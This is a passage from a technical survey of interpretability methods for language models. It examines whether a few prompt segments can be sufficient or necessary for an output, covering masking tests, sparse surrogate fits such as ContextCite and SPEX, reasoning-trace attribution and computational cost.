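*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and is one of the few studies to include closed commercial models. The models name the factors behind their output, and the researchers test whether the top three are necessary or sufficient. They record only whether the output changes, not by how much. In a pilot with GPT-5.4, factors the model ranked higher also tended to score higher, whether the researchers blanked a factor out or replaced it with a contrasting one. But stronger changes to the input gave higher necessity scores, so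 the scores depend on how the researchers change the input. The researchers chose to test three factors in advance, and the paper states that its test does not determine the best length for an explanation.

### How the search changes the number

Even with a fixed tolerance, the analyst has to find the segments. Take these four sentences, followed by the question "How old is Maria?" as fixed background:

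> Maria is 40. / Maria is twice as old as Tom. / Tom is as old as Ana. / Ana is 20.

Suppose the model answers "40" whenever the visible sentences determine Maria's age. The first sentence is sufficient by itself. The other three are also sufficient together, and the calculation needs all three. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no sentence can be dropped from either, but one has a single sentence and the other has three.

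Greedy addition starts with everything masked and repeatedly adds the segment that raises the score most. It finds "Maria is 40" in its first step. Backward removal starts with the full prompt and repeatedly masks the segment whose removal lowers the score least. At the start, masking any single sentence barely changes the score, so tiny differences decide which one is masked first. If that is "Maria is 40", the search ends up keeping the other three sentences.

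Suppose the first sentence is instead "Maria lives at number 40." None of the sentences about ages helps by itself, but the house number may raise the score of "40" because the number appears in the prompt, as "Drake" did in the riddle about the three children. In that case, greedy addition starts with the house number and needs all four sentences, while backward removal drops the house number first and ends with the right three.

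An analyst can catch some of these errors by running greedy addition and then trying to remove each chosen segment. With 12 segments, she can check all 4,096 masked states. This is impossible for longer prompts, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* notes that most methods that scale to larger inputs return sets that aren't the best available. A reported count of eight therefore means that one search found eight segments to be enough, but a smaller set may also be sufficient.

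*XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searches for several tokens jointly, but it looks for the tokens whose removal disrupts the model's output most. In its example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", the model can infer "doctor" from "patient" and vice versa, so a method that masks one token at a time would rank "his" first.

JoPA fixes the number of tokens to mask. It uses the gradient once to compute how strongly each token affects the probability of the original response, and starts by masking the tokens with the strongest effect. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, choosing both at random with a preference for tokens with strong effects, and keeps a swap if it makes the original response less likely. After many swaps, the tokens that remain masked are the explanation.

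Chang and colleagues tested this with three tokens per prompt, on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. The table gives the probability of the original response after masking, as a share of its probability with the full prompt, for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Three masked tokens | General instructions | News | Mental-health counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| Highest-ranked when masked one at a time | 60% | 91% | 76% |
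| Joint search | 55% | 60% | 71% |

The joint search does best on all three datasets, and its lead is by far the largest on news. With Vicuna-7B, a second model, its lead on news was smaller (32% against 38%). For LLaMA-2, the probability fell steeply over the first two masked tokens and more slowly up to five. Chang and colleagues conclude from this that a few tokens largely determine the response.

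This is evidence that a few tokens matter a lot, but not that they are sufficient. The experiment never keeps the three tokens and masks the rest, and even the best choice of three leaves more than half of LLaMA-2's original probability intact.

The two kinds of search also tend to return different sets. In the first version of the prompt, the analyst has to mask "Maria is 40" and at least one other sentence to stop the model from reading off or calculating Maria's age. In general, she has to mask at least one segment from every minimal sufficient set. If a prompt makes the same point in ten sentences, one may be enough to keep the answer, but she has to mask all ten to change it.

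### Small sets that mislead

A set of words can pass the sufficiency test without explaining how the model reached its prediction. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) showed this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. In question answering, sentiment analysis and other language tasks, this often left only one or two words that made no sense to a human reader, but the model was as confident as before.

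Those one or two words are sufficient by the definition above, because the model gives the same answer to the fragment. But the model may not have relied on them when given the full sentence. The paper attributes the behavior to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes in the input. A low segment count can therefore reflect a flaw in how the model responds to fragments.

These neural networks predate large language models. The more recent evaluations discussed here don't use input reduction, so they don't show whether current models keep their answers on such short fragments. An analyst could also make the opposite error, because a chatbot that sees three disconnected words may ask what the user means. The analyst would then conclude that three words are too few, even if those words determined the prediction on the original prompt.

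In a 2021 paper, Hase, Xie and Bansal object that this whole family of tests uses unnatural inputs. The objection is stronger for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. If the analyst chooses ten words from a 300-word prompt, the sufficiency test masks the other 290, while the comprehensiveness test masks only those ten. The claim that fewer than ten segments are sufficient therefore depends on the test with the less natural inputs.

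### Filling the gaps instead of masking them

The analyst can also test sufficiency without masks by replacing the rest of the prompt with other plausible text. Suppose she keeps only the word "boring" from a film review and samples many other reviews that contain it. The word is sufficient if the model gives nearly all of them a negative rating, but not if half of them call the film "never boring" and the model rates those as positive.

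Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove more generally that if a model's output varies among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. In the film review example, "boring" is sufficient under a distribution that contains only the negative reviews but insufficient under an even mixture of the two kinds.

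A masking test is an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs contains only one, the kept words with blanks around them. At the other extreme, the prediction must stay the same for every possible replacement of the missing text. Few short explanations of a language model could pass that test, since a replacement such as "None of the above is true" can change almost any prediction. The claim that three segments are sufficient is therefore incomplete unless the analyst specifies what replaces the other segments.

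Nguyen and colleagues let the model itself supply the alternatives. They study explanations in ordinary language, including chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) and justifications that it writes afterwards. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input.
2. It writes an explanation of its answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs to which the same explanation could apply.
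4. It answers the question for each alternative, and the researchers compare these outputs with the original one.

For the hotel review, the explanation might be that the guest found bedbugs. The model would generate other reviews that mention bedbugs and predict for each whether the guest would return. If these predictions vary widely, the bedbugs don't explain the original "No".

Nguyen and colleagues found that the explanations were generally insufficient, even in a setting they consider favourable to the model. Larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. The results agreed with targeted tests where these were possible, such as checking whether an explanation mentions a hint that changed the answer. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest sufficiency scores from the model's internal state at the last token.

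These results concern what models write about themselves, so they don't show how many segments of a prompt are sufficient. A vague explanation can fail even if the prediction depends on only two words. But researchers could adapt the procedure by keeping ten segments and letting the model write the rest of the prompt.

Filling the gaps with a language model would avoid unnatural inputs, but a good model will often restore the missing evidence. Given "in a hospital in Lisbon" and "sent a letter in", it may well fill in "Portuguese". The kept segments would then look sufficient because the model can predict the others from them, even if the original prediction relied on the others directly. This test would probably give lower segment counts for stereotyped texts, whose gaps are easy to fill, than for unusual ones.

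### Evidence from recent evaluations

Most recent evaluations compare methods for scoring words and don't try to find the smallest sufficient set, but they still give some information about how many words must be kept.

Before Huang and Chan rescaled the scores in the test described above for attention weights, the methods kept very different numbers of words. These are the results for long film reviews and Llama:

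| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.03 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.13 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.14 |

A sufficiency of 0 means the output is no closer to the original than if every word were blank, and 1 means it is identical to the original. Eight words therefore recovered about 3% of the distance, which is evidence against the claim about ten segments if segments are words. But the test draws words at random according to their scores, so these weren't the best eight. And since 80 words recovered only 13%, much of the loss probably comes from the blank embeddings.

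Huang and Chan used the rescaled scores and varied the share of words kept from 5% to 95%. Good sufficiency at small shares indicates that a method has found compact evidence, meaning a few words that are enough to support the prediction, while good comprehensiveness over the whole range indicates evidence spread over many words. The methods beat random scores only when they kept more than about half of the words, so Huang and Chan didn't find compact evidence.

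Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, weights each token by its attention and by how strongly the attention output affects the target token. It has the best average comprehensiveness on both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but does slightly worse than plain attention on sufficiency. Huang and Chan infer that it captures broad evidence better than it ranks the few most important words.

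The evidence for the first half of this claim is thin. In one of the two models, Grad-ELLM's lead comes entirely from a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, where it scored 2.40 on comprehensiveness. That score means removing some of the words shifted the prediction 2.4 times as far as blanking all of them, so it is hard to interpret as a share of the evidence. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and attention averages 0.57. In the other model, Grad-ELLM leads the next-best method by 0.520 to 0.517.

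Unequal numbers of kept words may also affect the faithfulness scores of *Noiser*, which adds noise to embeddings. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the tests without rescaling, so part of *Noiser*'s large lead over other methods could come from keeping more words.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't depend on blank embeddings. The highest-scoring half of the words is given to a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo, which has to predict the missing word. The answerability rate is the number of prompts for which it predicts correctly. They report that *Noiser* does better on this test than the existing methods.

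The prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" has seven words, so the judge would be given three or four of them. It could probably answer "basketball" from "LeBron James" alone, but the models being explained are much smaller and may also need the word "sport". The test therefore measures whether the words are enough for a well-informed reader, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe it as a measure of plausibility. Because it always keeps half of the words, it also can't show whether fewer would be enough.

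In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues design prompts that should each have a small sufficient set. (This is not the Zhang group that made the claim about ten segments.) They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in hundreds or thousands of tokens of unrelated text, and ask for the password at the end. After checking that the model answers correctly, they apply seven scoring methods, mostly to LLaMA-2-7B, and compute the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

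Even in the shortest prompts, the unrelated text received more than half of the total score. The hit ratio dropped steeply once prompts exceeded about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 tokens several methods gave every token nearly the same score. At 10,000 tokens, the unrelated text received over 90% of the total.

Short explanations can be more accurate than these figures suggest. Suppose 60 relevant tokens get a score of 10 each and 9,940 irrelevant ones get a score of 1 each. The hit ratio is only about 6%, but every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one, so the top ten would contain no mistakes. However, in one example with 1,000 tokens, *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* shows high scores on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "of" in the unrelated text. At least some methods therefore also rank tokens incorrectly.

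Long distractors can draw attention away from the password and lower the log-odds of "Yin" without changing the answer, so the assumption that the unrelated text has no effect is also too strong. A faithful explanation of the score would have to include the distractors' effect.

The position of a sentence can also matter. When the researchers inserted three sentences with different passwords, the model consistently gave the first password the highest probability. Adding a bias to the attention on the second sentence raised the probability of its password from about 14% to about 40%, which made it the model's answer. The researchers used this to build a scoring method that learns an attention bias for each token and treats the size of that bias as the token's importance. In their tests, it improved on existing methods by 10% to 30%.

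None of these hit ratios directly measures sufficiency. To measure it, one would keep the ten highest-scoring tokens or sentences, mask the rest and check whether the model still answers "Yin". Ten sentences should pass this test easily if the method ranks the hidden sentence near the top. Ten tokens are less likely to pass, because the hidden sentence alone has eleven words and the model needs enough of them to connect the password with the question.

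## Searching a long prompt or reasoning trace for the segments that matter

An analyst who doesn't know in advance which segments matter can keep them all as candidates, mask many random subsets of the prompt, and run the model on each. She then fits a surrogate that predicts the model's score from which segments are visible. Segments that aren't needed for this prediction get a weight of zero. This avoids the main weakness of the interaction studies, in which researchers pick a small set of words before they start. But she can test only a tiny fraction of the ways to mask a long prompt, so she has to assume something about the rest. Analysts usually assume that few segments or few interactions matter, which is close to the claim she wants to test.

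### One weight per sentence

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method of this kind that later studies still use as a baseline. Its segments are the sentences of the documents that a user supplies along with a question. The question itself is fixed background. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents in place.
2. The analyst draws random masks, in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, and deletes the other sentences.
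3. For each mask, she computes the probability $p$ that the model would write the same answer and converts it to log-odds.
4. She fits a linear surrogate to these scores.

With $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ stays and 0 otherwise, the surrogate for $d$ sentences is

$$\hat g(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

The fit chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g(v^{(j)}) - \hat g(v^{(j)})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|,$$

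where $n$ is the number of masks and $g$ is the measured log-odds. The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression the LASSO. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

Here $p$ is the probability of the whole answer, or of one chosen sentence in it, so the score differs from Zhang and colleagues' sum of log-odds over tokens. For long answers $p$ is tiny, so its log-odds nearly equal its log-probability.

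In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 masks was enough to find the two sentences that the answer mostly depends on. The measured scores fall into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences are visible, and the effect of deleting both is close to the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. With 32 masks, deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting sentences chosen by attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning.

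They tested their claim that a handful of sentences is often enough by deleting each sentence of 1,000 news articles and 1,000 Wikipedia articles individually, rather than by relying on the fitted weights. They called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long contexts. This is better evidence than a sparse fit, but like any leave-one-out test, it misses sentences whose facts are repeated elsewhere. The threshold can also exclude sentences that matter together, since four sentences that each change the probability by a factor of 1.8 can together change it by a factor of ten.

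They also had the model answer again from only the highest-scoring sentences. Its answers became more accurate with the top 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and with the top 8 to 128 on questions about Wikipedia articles. But on HotpotQA the model saw more than the selected sentences, because the shortened prompt included every document that contained one. On the Wikipedia questions, the largest selection, 128 sentences, was longer than the average article (103). Higher accuracy also means that the model changed some of its answers, so the test measures whether the selected sentences help the model, not whether they explain its original output.

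When the segments were single words, the surrogate predicted the effects of random masks less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words interact too strongly for a linear surrogate. They list the eight highest weights for each of two answers about American football games. The weights run from 14.1 down to 0.87 for an answer about a scoreless third quarter, and from 7.28 down to 0.77 for one about a 26-yard field goal. Even a weight of 0.77 more than doubles the odds of the answer. Since the lists stop at eight, more than ten words could well have weights large enough to double the odds.

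### How repetition hides a segment

A linear weight is the average change in score from restoring a sentence to a context that is missing about half of the others, so it can detect some redundancy that leave-one-out misses. In the "boring and disappointing" example, where either adjective alone is enough to add 2 to the score, restoring "boring" adds 2 if "disappointing" is masked and nothing otherwise. Its weight is the average of the two, 1, while leave-one-out gives it 0.

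This advantage disappears quickly with more repetition. If seven sentences contain the same fact and any one of them adds 2 to the score, each sentence changes the score only when the other six are missing. This happens in one of 64 masks, so each sentence's weight is 2/64, or about 0.03. With many independent masks, the penalty lowers each weight by $4\lambda = 0.04$, which sets all seven to zero. The most repeated fact in a document can therefore be left out of the explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear surrogate may fail when many sources contain the same information.

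### Searching for interactions as well

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search a whole prompt for interactions, not just for separate effects. They use a different set of building blocks from the AND and OR interactions described earlier. The Fourier form of the score is

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(S), \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(T),$$

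where $N$ is the set of all $n$ segments and $T$ the visible ones. Each coefficient $F(S)$ is either added or subtracted, depending on whether an even or odd number of segments in $S$ are visible.

In the "green hand" example, the scores were −2, −1.5, −1.8 and 3. The coefficients are −0.575 for the empty set (the average score), −1.325 for "green", −1.175 for "hand" and 1.075 for the pair. When both words are visible, the two single-word coefficients change sign, so the score is −0.575 + 1.325 + 1.175 + 1.075 = 3.

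An AND interaction between many segments amplifies noise in the scores, but a Fourier coefficient averages over all masked states, so the noise partly cancels. The squares of the coefficients also add up to the variance of the scores, which leads to the measure that Kang and colleagues call faithfulness:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_T \left(v(T) - \hat v(T)\right)^2}{\sum_T \left(v(T) - \bar v\right)^2},$$

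where $\hat v$ is the surrogate and $\bar v$ the average score. A perfect surrogate has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the average has 0. Without the pair's coefficient, the "green hand" surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.73. This is the best that any linear surrogate can do here, however many masks the analyst runs, because the rest of the variance comes from the joint effect.

A prompt of 400 words has about $10^{120}$ coefficients. SPEX finds the large ones without trying them all:

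1. It draws three groups of random masks. Each group consists of blocks of 256 masks, with a structure that allows the Fourier calculation on each block separately.
2. The model scores every mask. The calculation turns each block of 256 scores into 256 sums, and each sum mixes the coefficients of a huge number of word sets.
3. The blocks within a group differ only in that certain words switch between masked and visible. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the words in its set switch. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, its pattern of signs across the blocks works like a barcode for the set.
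4. SPEX reads the barcode with a method from telecommunications that corrects a limited number of errors. It then subtracts the coefficient it has found from the corresponding sums in all three groups. This can leave other sums with a single large coefficient, so it repeats the process until it finds no more.

The standard setting can identify sets of up to about five words. It needs 35,328 model calls for a text of 216 to 466 words and only 43,008 for a text of 974 to 1,992 words.

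Kang and colleagues used the method on a question that GPT-4o mini gets wrong 92% of the time. The question resembles the trolley problem, except that the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. One of the strongest interactions favouring the wrong answer combines both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which a list of single-word weights would not reveal. These words belong to the familiar version of the dilemma, which suggests that the model was answering that version.

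Some of their results on longer datasets are below. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rates the film reviews as positive or negative. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers the questions in HotpotQA and DROP. The DROP questions require counting or arithmetic.

| Input | Coefficients found | $R^2$ of SPEX | $R^2$ of best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
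| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX beats the linear fits throughout, but its lead is small on the long DROP passages, where it explains less than half of the variance. In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed for each answer, at most three per question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction is among exactly the three marked sentences. For contexts of this length, though, the average surrogate has 73 coefficients and still leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained. So three sentences may justify an answer without explaining how the model's score varies.

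### Boosted trees

Tens of thousands of calls are a lot for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by exploiting a pattern called hierarchy. If a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one word usually have large ones too. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, if "never" and "fails" together have a large coefficient, each word alone would usually have one too. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, after running SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. On average, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

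ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. It masks random subsets of the words and records the model's scores.
2. It trains boosted trees to predict the scores. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "never" is visible and, if so, whether "fails" is. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, which requires no further calls to the model.
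4. It keeps the largest coefficients and can fit their values again to the recorded scores, if that improves predictions.

A tree can only add a new split below its existing ones, so it tends to find a pair of words by first splitting on one of them. This makes trees well suited to hierarchical interactions, and Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that trees do worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical.

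On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Across four datasets, it was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks, while the linear fit levelled off. The comparison used $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ segments, or roughly 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word text.

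For the film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set extracted from the trees. This number is often the closest thing to a count of what matters in a long text, but it counts sets of words, not individual words. If no set has more than four words, the 200 sets must involve at least nine different words, because eight words form only 162 such sets. They must involve at least 20 words if every set is a single word or a pair, and at least 100 if half the sets are single words. Kang and colleagues say that the sets they find usually have fewer than five words, and hierarchy favours many small sets over a few words in every possible combination, so the true number of words is probably well above ten. The reviews also test a sentiment classifier, which can draw on evidence in almost any sentence, so a model that predicts one next word may need fewer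 words.

Butler and colleagues also use the surrogate to choose the $r$ words whose removal should change the output most. They mask these words and measure

$$\frac{|v(N) - v(N \setminus S_r)|}{|v(N)|},$$

where $S_r$ is the chosen set. The words that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than those that the linear fit chose. As in Chang and colleagues' experiments, choosing words jointly is an advantage. But these removal curves measure comprehensiveness, so they don't show whether the same words would be sufficient.

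### What a high R² leaves open

A random mask keeps about half of the segments. For a 400-word text, 95% of random masks keep between 180 and 220 words. $R^2$ therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model on text with about half its words masked. Sufficiency compares the full prompt with a prompt that shows only ten words, and both are far outside the 180–220 range.

$R^2$ also discounts small effects, because it squares them. As an invented example, suppose a linear surrogate is exact for a context of 42 sentences, two with a weight of 4 and 40 with a weight of 0.3. A sentence with weight $w$ contributes $w^2/4$ to the variance across random masks, so the two strong sentences contribute 8 and the 40 weak ones together contribute only 0.9. A surrogate with just the two strong sentences therefore has an $R^2$ of 0.90.

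Yet the weak sentences together add 12 points to the full prompt's score, and the two strong ones add 8. If the analyst keeps only the strong sentences, she gets 8 of 20 points, a sufficiency of 40%. She can't see this from the surrogate, because its constant includes the 6 points that the weak sentences add on average. She would find out only by running the model on the two strong sentences alone.

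Small effects in real prompts have mixed signs and may largely cancel, but they are another reason why an $R^2$ of 0.76, as in the longer film reviews, can't establish that a list of segments is sufficient.

### Sparsity that comes from the method

The Antarctica example has 98 sentences and 32 masks, so the fit must estimate 98 weights and a constant from 32 measurements. Infinitely many combinations of weights fit such data equally well, and the LASSO penalty selects one with a small sum of absolute weights. A LASSO fit generally has no more non-zero weights than masks, so it would return at most 32 non-zero weights even if all 98 sentences mattered equally.

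A smaller invented example shows how the fit can return too few segments, and the wrong ones. Sentences B and C each add 1 to the score, while A has no effect. By chance, the analyst draws only three masks:

| Visible sentences | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |

The true weights, 1 for B and 1 for C, fit these scores and sum to 2. A weight of 1 for A alone fits them equally well but sums to 1, so it has the lower penalty. The explanation then has one segment instead of two, and that segment has no effect on the model's score. A fourth mask with B and C visible would reveal the error, because the surrogate predicts 0 and the model gives 2.

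Long texts can easily have more sentences than there are masks. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the datasets used to test ContextCite, average 166 sentences and have up to 872. Tang and colleagues use ContextCite as one of their methods for scoring whole conversations. With 64 masks, a conversation of 80 sentences would already have more weights than measurements.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain why few masks can still be enough. If only $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of masks required grows in proportion to $k \log d$, so it depends mainly on how many sentences matter and only weakly on the length of the text. The argument is sound, but it assumes that $k$ is small. If an analyst relies on that assumption to use only 32 masks, the short list of sentences that results isn't evidence that few sentences matter.

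SPEX has no L1 penalty, but its results raise a similar question. It found 370 coefficients in the shortest film reviews and only 82 in the longest, while $R^2$ fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Each word probably has a smaller effect in a long review, so more of the coefficients are too weak for SPEX to detect, although longer reviews could also be simpler in some respects. In the shortest reviews, where SPEX could match the scores almost perfectly, its explanations were hardly sparse, needing 37% of all possible coefficients on average.

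Other methods favor a small number of segments more directly. Tang and colleagues' procedure keeps at most three earlier turns at each step by default, then drops any that score below 85% of the best score. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to select the prompt sentences behind an answer when only the text of the answer is available (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*). The training objective includes an L1 penalty on the selection, and they then apply a cut-off to determine which sentences count. These are reasonable ways to get a readable explanation, but its length is partly the designers' choice.

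An analyst can check for this by doubling the number of masks and seeing whether the number of non-zero weights grows with it. She can also repeat the fit with fresh sets of masks. If the list of selected segments keeps changing, it mostly reflects which masks were drawn. She should also test the surrogate on masked states left out of the fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend this and use a rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and measured scores. A surrogate whose predictions are all half as large as they should be still gets the order right, so it is worth measuring the size of the errors as well.

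An even more direct check is to replace the model's score with an artificial one to which 40 sentences each add 0.5. If the method reports only eight of them, its short lists for the real model are little evidence that the model relies on few sentences.

### Answers the model already knows

Sometimes a method gives no segment a large weight. When Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and named the party he represented, the highest weight ContextCite gave any sentence was 0.039, a 4% change in the odds. The model may have known the answer from its training. But the article probably mentions his party, the Liberals, many times, and repetition also makes weights small. Running the model once without the article would distinguish these explanations. If the answer stays likely, the model didn't need the article. If it becomes unlikely, the article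 contains the evidence but repeats it.

When the model can answer the question without the document, no sentence of the document is necessary and the smallest sufficient set is empty. The measure of sufficiency also becomes unstable, because it divides by the difference between the scores with and without the document, which is close to zero. The prediction still depends on the question, but the question is held fixed here and isn't counted as a segment.

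Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, consider such scores unfaithful. In their view, a passage that supports the answer contributes to it whether or not the model has learned the same facts, so its score should stay the same. To test whether it does, they ranked the context segments with ContextCite and three other methods, before and after training a model further on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then measured how similar each method's two rankings were, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most of the weight to the top places. For Llama-3-8B, the similarity was between 0.36 and 0.43 across the four methods. They also found that the methods couldn't be adapted to distinguish passages whose content the model had learned from passages that were new to it.

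Under the definition of faithfulness used for masking, a passage should score near zero if removing it has no effect. A model that has learned the facts is a different model, so a faithful ranking should be able to change after that learning. Someone who checks an answer against its sources would understandably want a supporting passage to keep its score. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should list the segments that support an answer or those that change it, and the two lists can have very different lengths.

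Trinh and colleagues also measure sufficiency and necessity by whether the model answers correctly. For Llama-3-8B before the extra training, the segment ContextCite ranked highest recovered 38% of the accuracy gained from the full context, and its top three recovered 63%. Removing those three lost 50% of the gain. The figures seem noisy, since the share recovered by another method, TokenShapley, fell from 59% with two segments to 30% with three. Still, three segments were clearly not enough to replace the full context with any of the four methods.

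### Conversations and reasoning traces

ContextCite holds the earlier part of an answer fixed while explaining a later part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If a sentence in the document gives the year of birth, the method should find it when explaining the first statement. It may find nothing for the second, because the model can calculate the age from the first.

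The same problem grows in long conversations, as in the airline assistant example. Tang and colleagues call the loss of the original source "provenance collapse". Their remedy is the repeated tracing described earlier, which stops when it reaches text from the user. When a turn contains a tool result, such as the output of a database lookup, tracing continues from the turn in which the assistant called the tool.

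In conversations with customer-service agents, the longest such chain behind a statement averaged 6.9 steps and reached 17. A statement can therefore depend directly on one segment and indirectly on ten or more, so a claim of "fewer than ten" needs to specify whether it counts direct or indirect dependencies. An open model traced these conversations, but GPT-4.1 had written the assistant's turns, so the results describe where information appears in the transcript and don't show which parts GPT-4.1 used.

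Reasoning traces, the text that many models write before they answer, raise a further question because the segments are the model's own output. Take a short invented trace about a train that leaves at 14:10 and travels for 95 minutes:

> One hour after 14:10 is 15:10. / Another 35 minutes makes 15:45. / So the train arrives at 15:45.

An analyst can mask one sentence, keep the others and measure how likely the model still is to answer "15:45". Masking the second sentence will change little, because the third repeats the time. She can also cut the trace before the second sentence and have the model rewrite the rest. This method includes the sentence's effect on everything after it, but a capable model will redo the sum, so possibly no sentence in the trace matters by this measure, just as no sentence of a document matters if the model already knows the answer.

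In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) apply the second approach to harder problems. They generate many continuations from just before a sentence and compare their final answers with those of continuations that include it. From the first set, they discard any continuation that begins by restating the original sentence. The largest effects tended to come from sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step, rather than from those that carry out a calculation.

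These effects are on the answer the model eventually reaches, so a sentence that changes the plan can be decisive even if the final token depends directly only on the last line of the trace. One segment may be enough to explain that token, but explaining why the model reached this answer rather than another may require a sentence from every point where the reasoning could have gone differently.

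## What an explanation costs in model calls and time

The remark about ten segments is mainly an argument about computation. An exact analysis takes 1,024 model calls for ten segments and 1,048,576 for twenty. A limit of ten saves much less computation with methods that don't need every masked state, but those methods also detect less.

### Running times for exact interactions

Zhang and colleagues report that calculating all interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average. They trained their models on eight V100 GPUs but don't say what hardware they used for this step. If the timed inputs had ten candidate words each, an input with twenty would take 8.5 to 14 hours at the same rate.

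Some of this time goes into optimising how the scores are split between AND and OR interactions, rather than into running the model. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode reruns the model on every masked state in each round of this optimisation, but the scores don't change between rounds, so a sensible implementation would store them. With twenty segments, the optimiser would adjust about two million numbers, one for the split and one for the noise correction in each masked state.

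*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* covers 15 combinations of model and dataset. With 100 cases per combination and ten phrases per case, explaining every case takes about 1.5 million model calls. At Zhang and colleagues' rate for smaller models, the 1,500 explanations would take 13 to 21 hours. With twenty phrases per case, they would take 1.5 to 2.5 years.

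### Why scoring is cheaper than generating

A model generates a 200-token answer in 200 successive steps, because each token depends on the ones before it. Scoring an existing answer takes only one forward pass. The analyst appends the answer to the masked prompt, and the model computes a next-token distribution at every position in parallel, which gives the probabilities of all 200 answer tokens. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens don't affect a token's probability.

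The legal study scores a single verdict under every mask in this way. Scoring a 200-token answer under 1,024 masks requires 1,024 forward passes, while generating a new answer for each mask would require about 200,000 successive steps. The passes are also independent, so a GPU can process many masked prompts at once.

But a fixed answer can only become more or less likely, so the scores don't show what the model would have written instead. In the robbery case, the researchers kept scoring "Robbery" after replacing "a judge" with "a volunteer", to make the two explanations comparable. They had to let the model generate again to learn that the verdict had changed.

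Generation is also unavoidable if the analyst wants to include effects that pass through a reasoning trace.

### Budgets compared

The table gives the number of scoring calls for one prediction, excluding the work of generating the answer first. The linear fit uses 32 masks, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' main tests. The last row follows Butler and colleagues' rule of $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ masks.

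| Method | 10 segments | 20 segments | 100 segments | 500 segments | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
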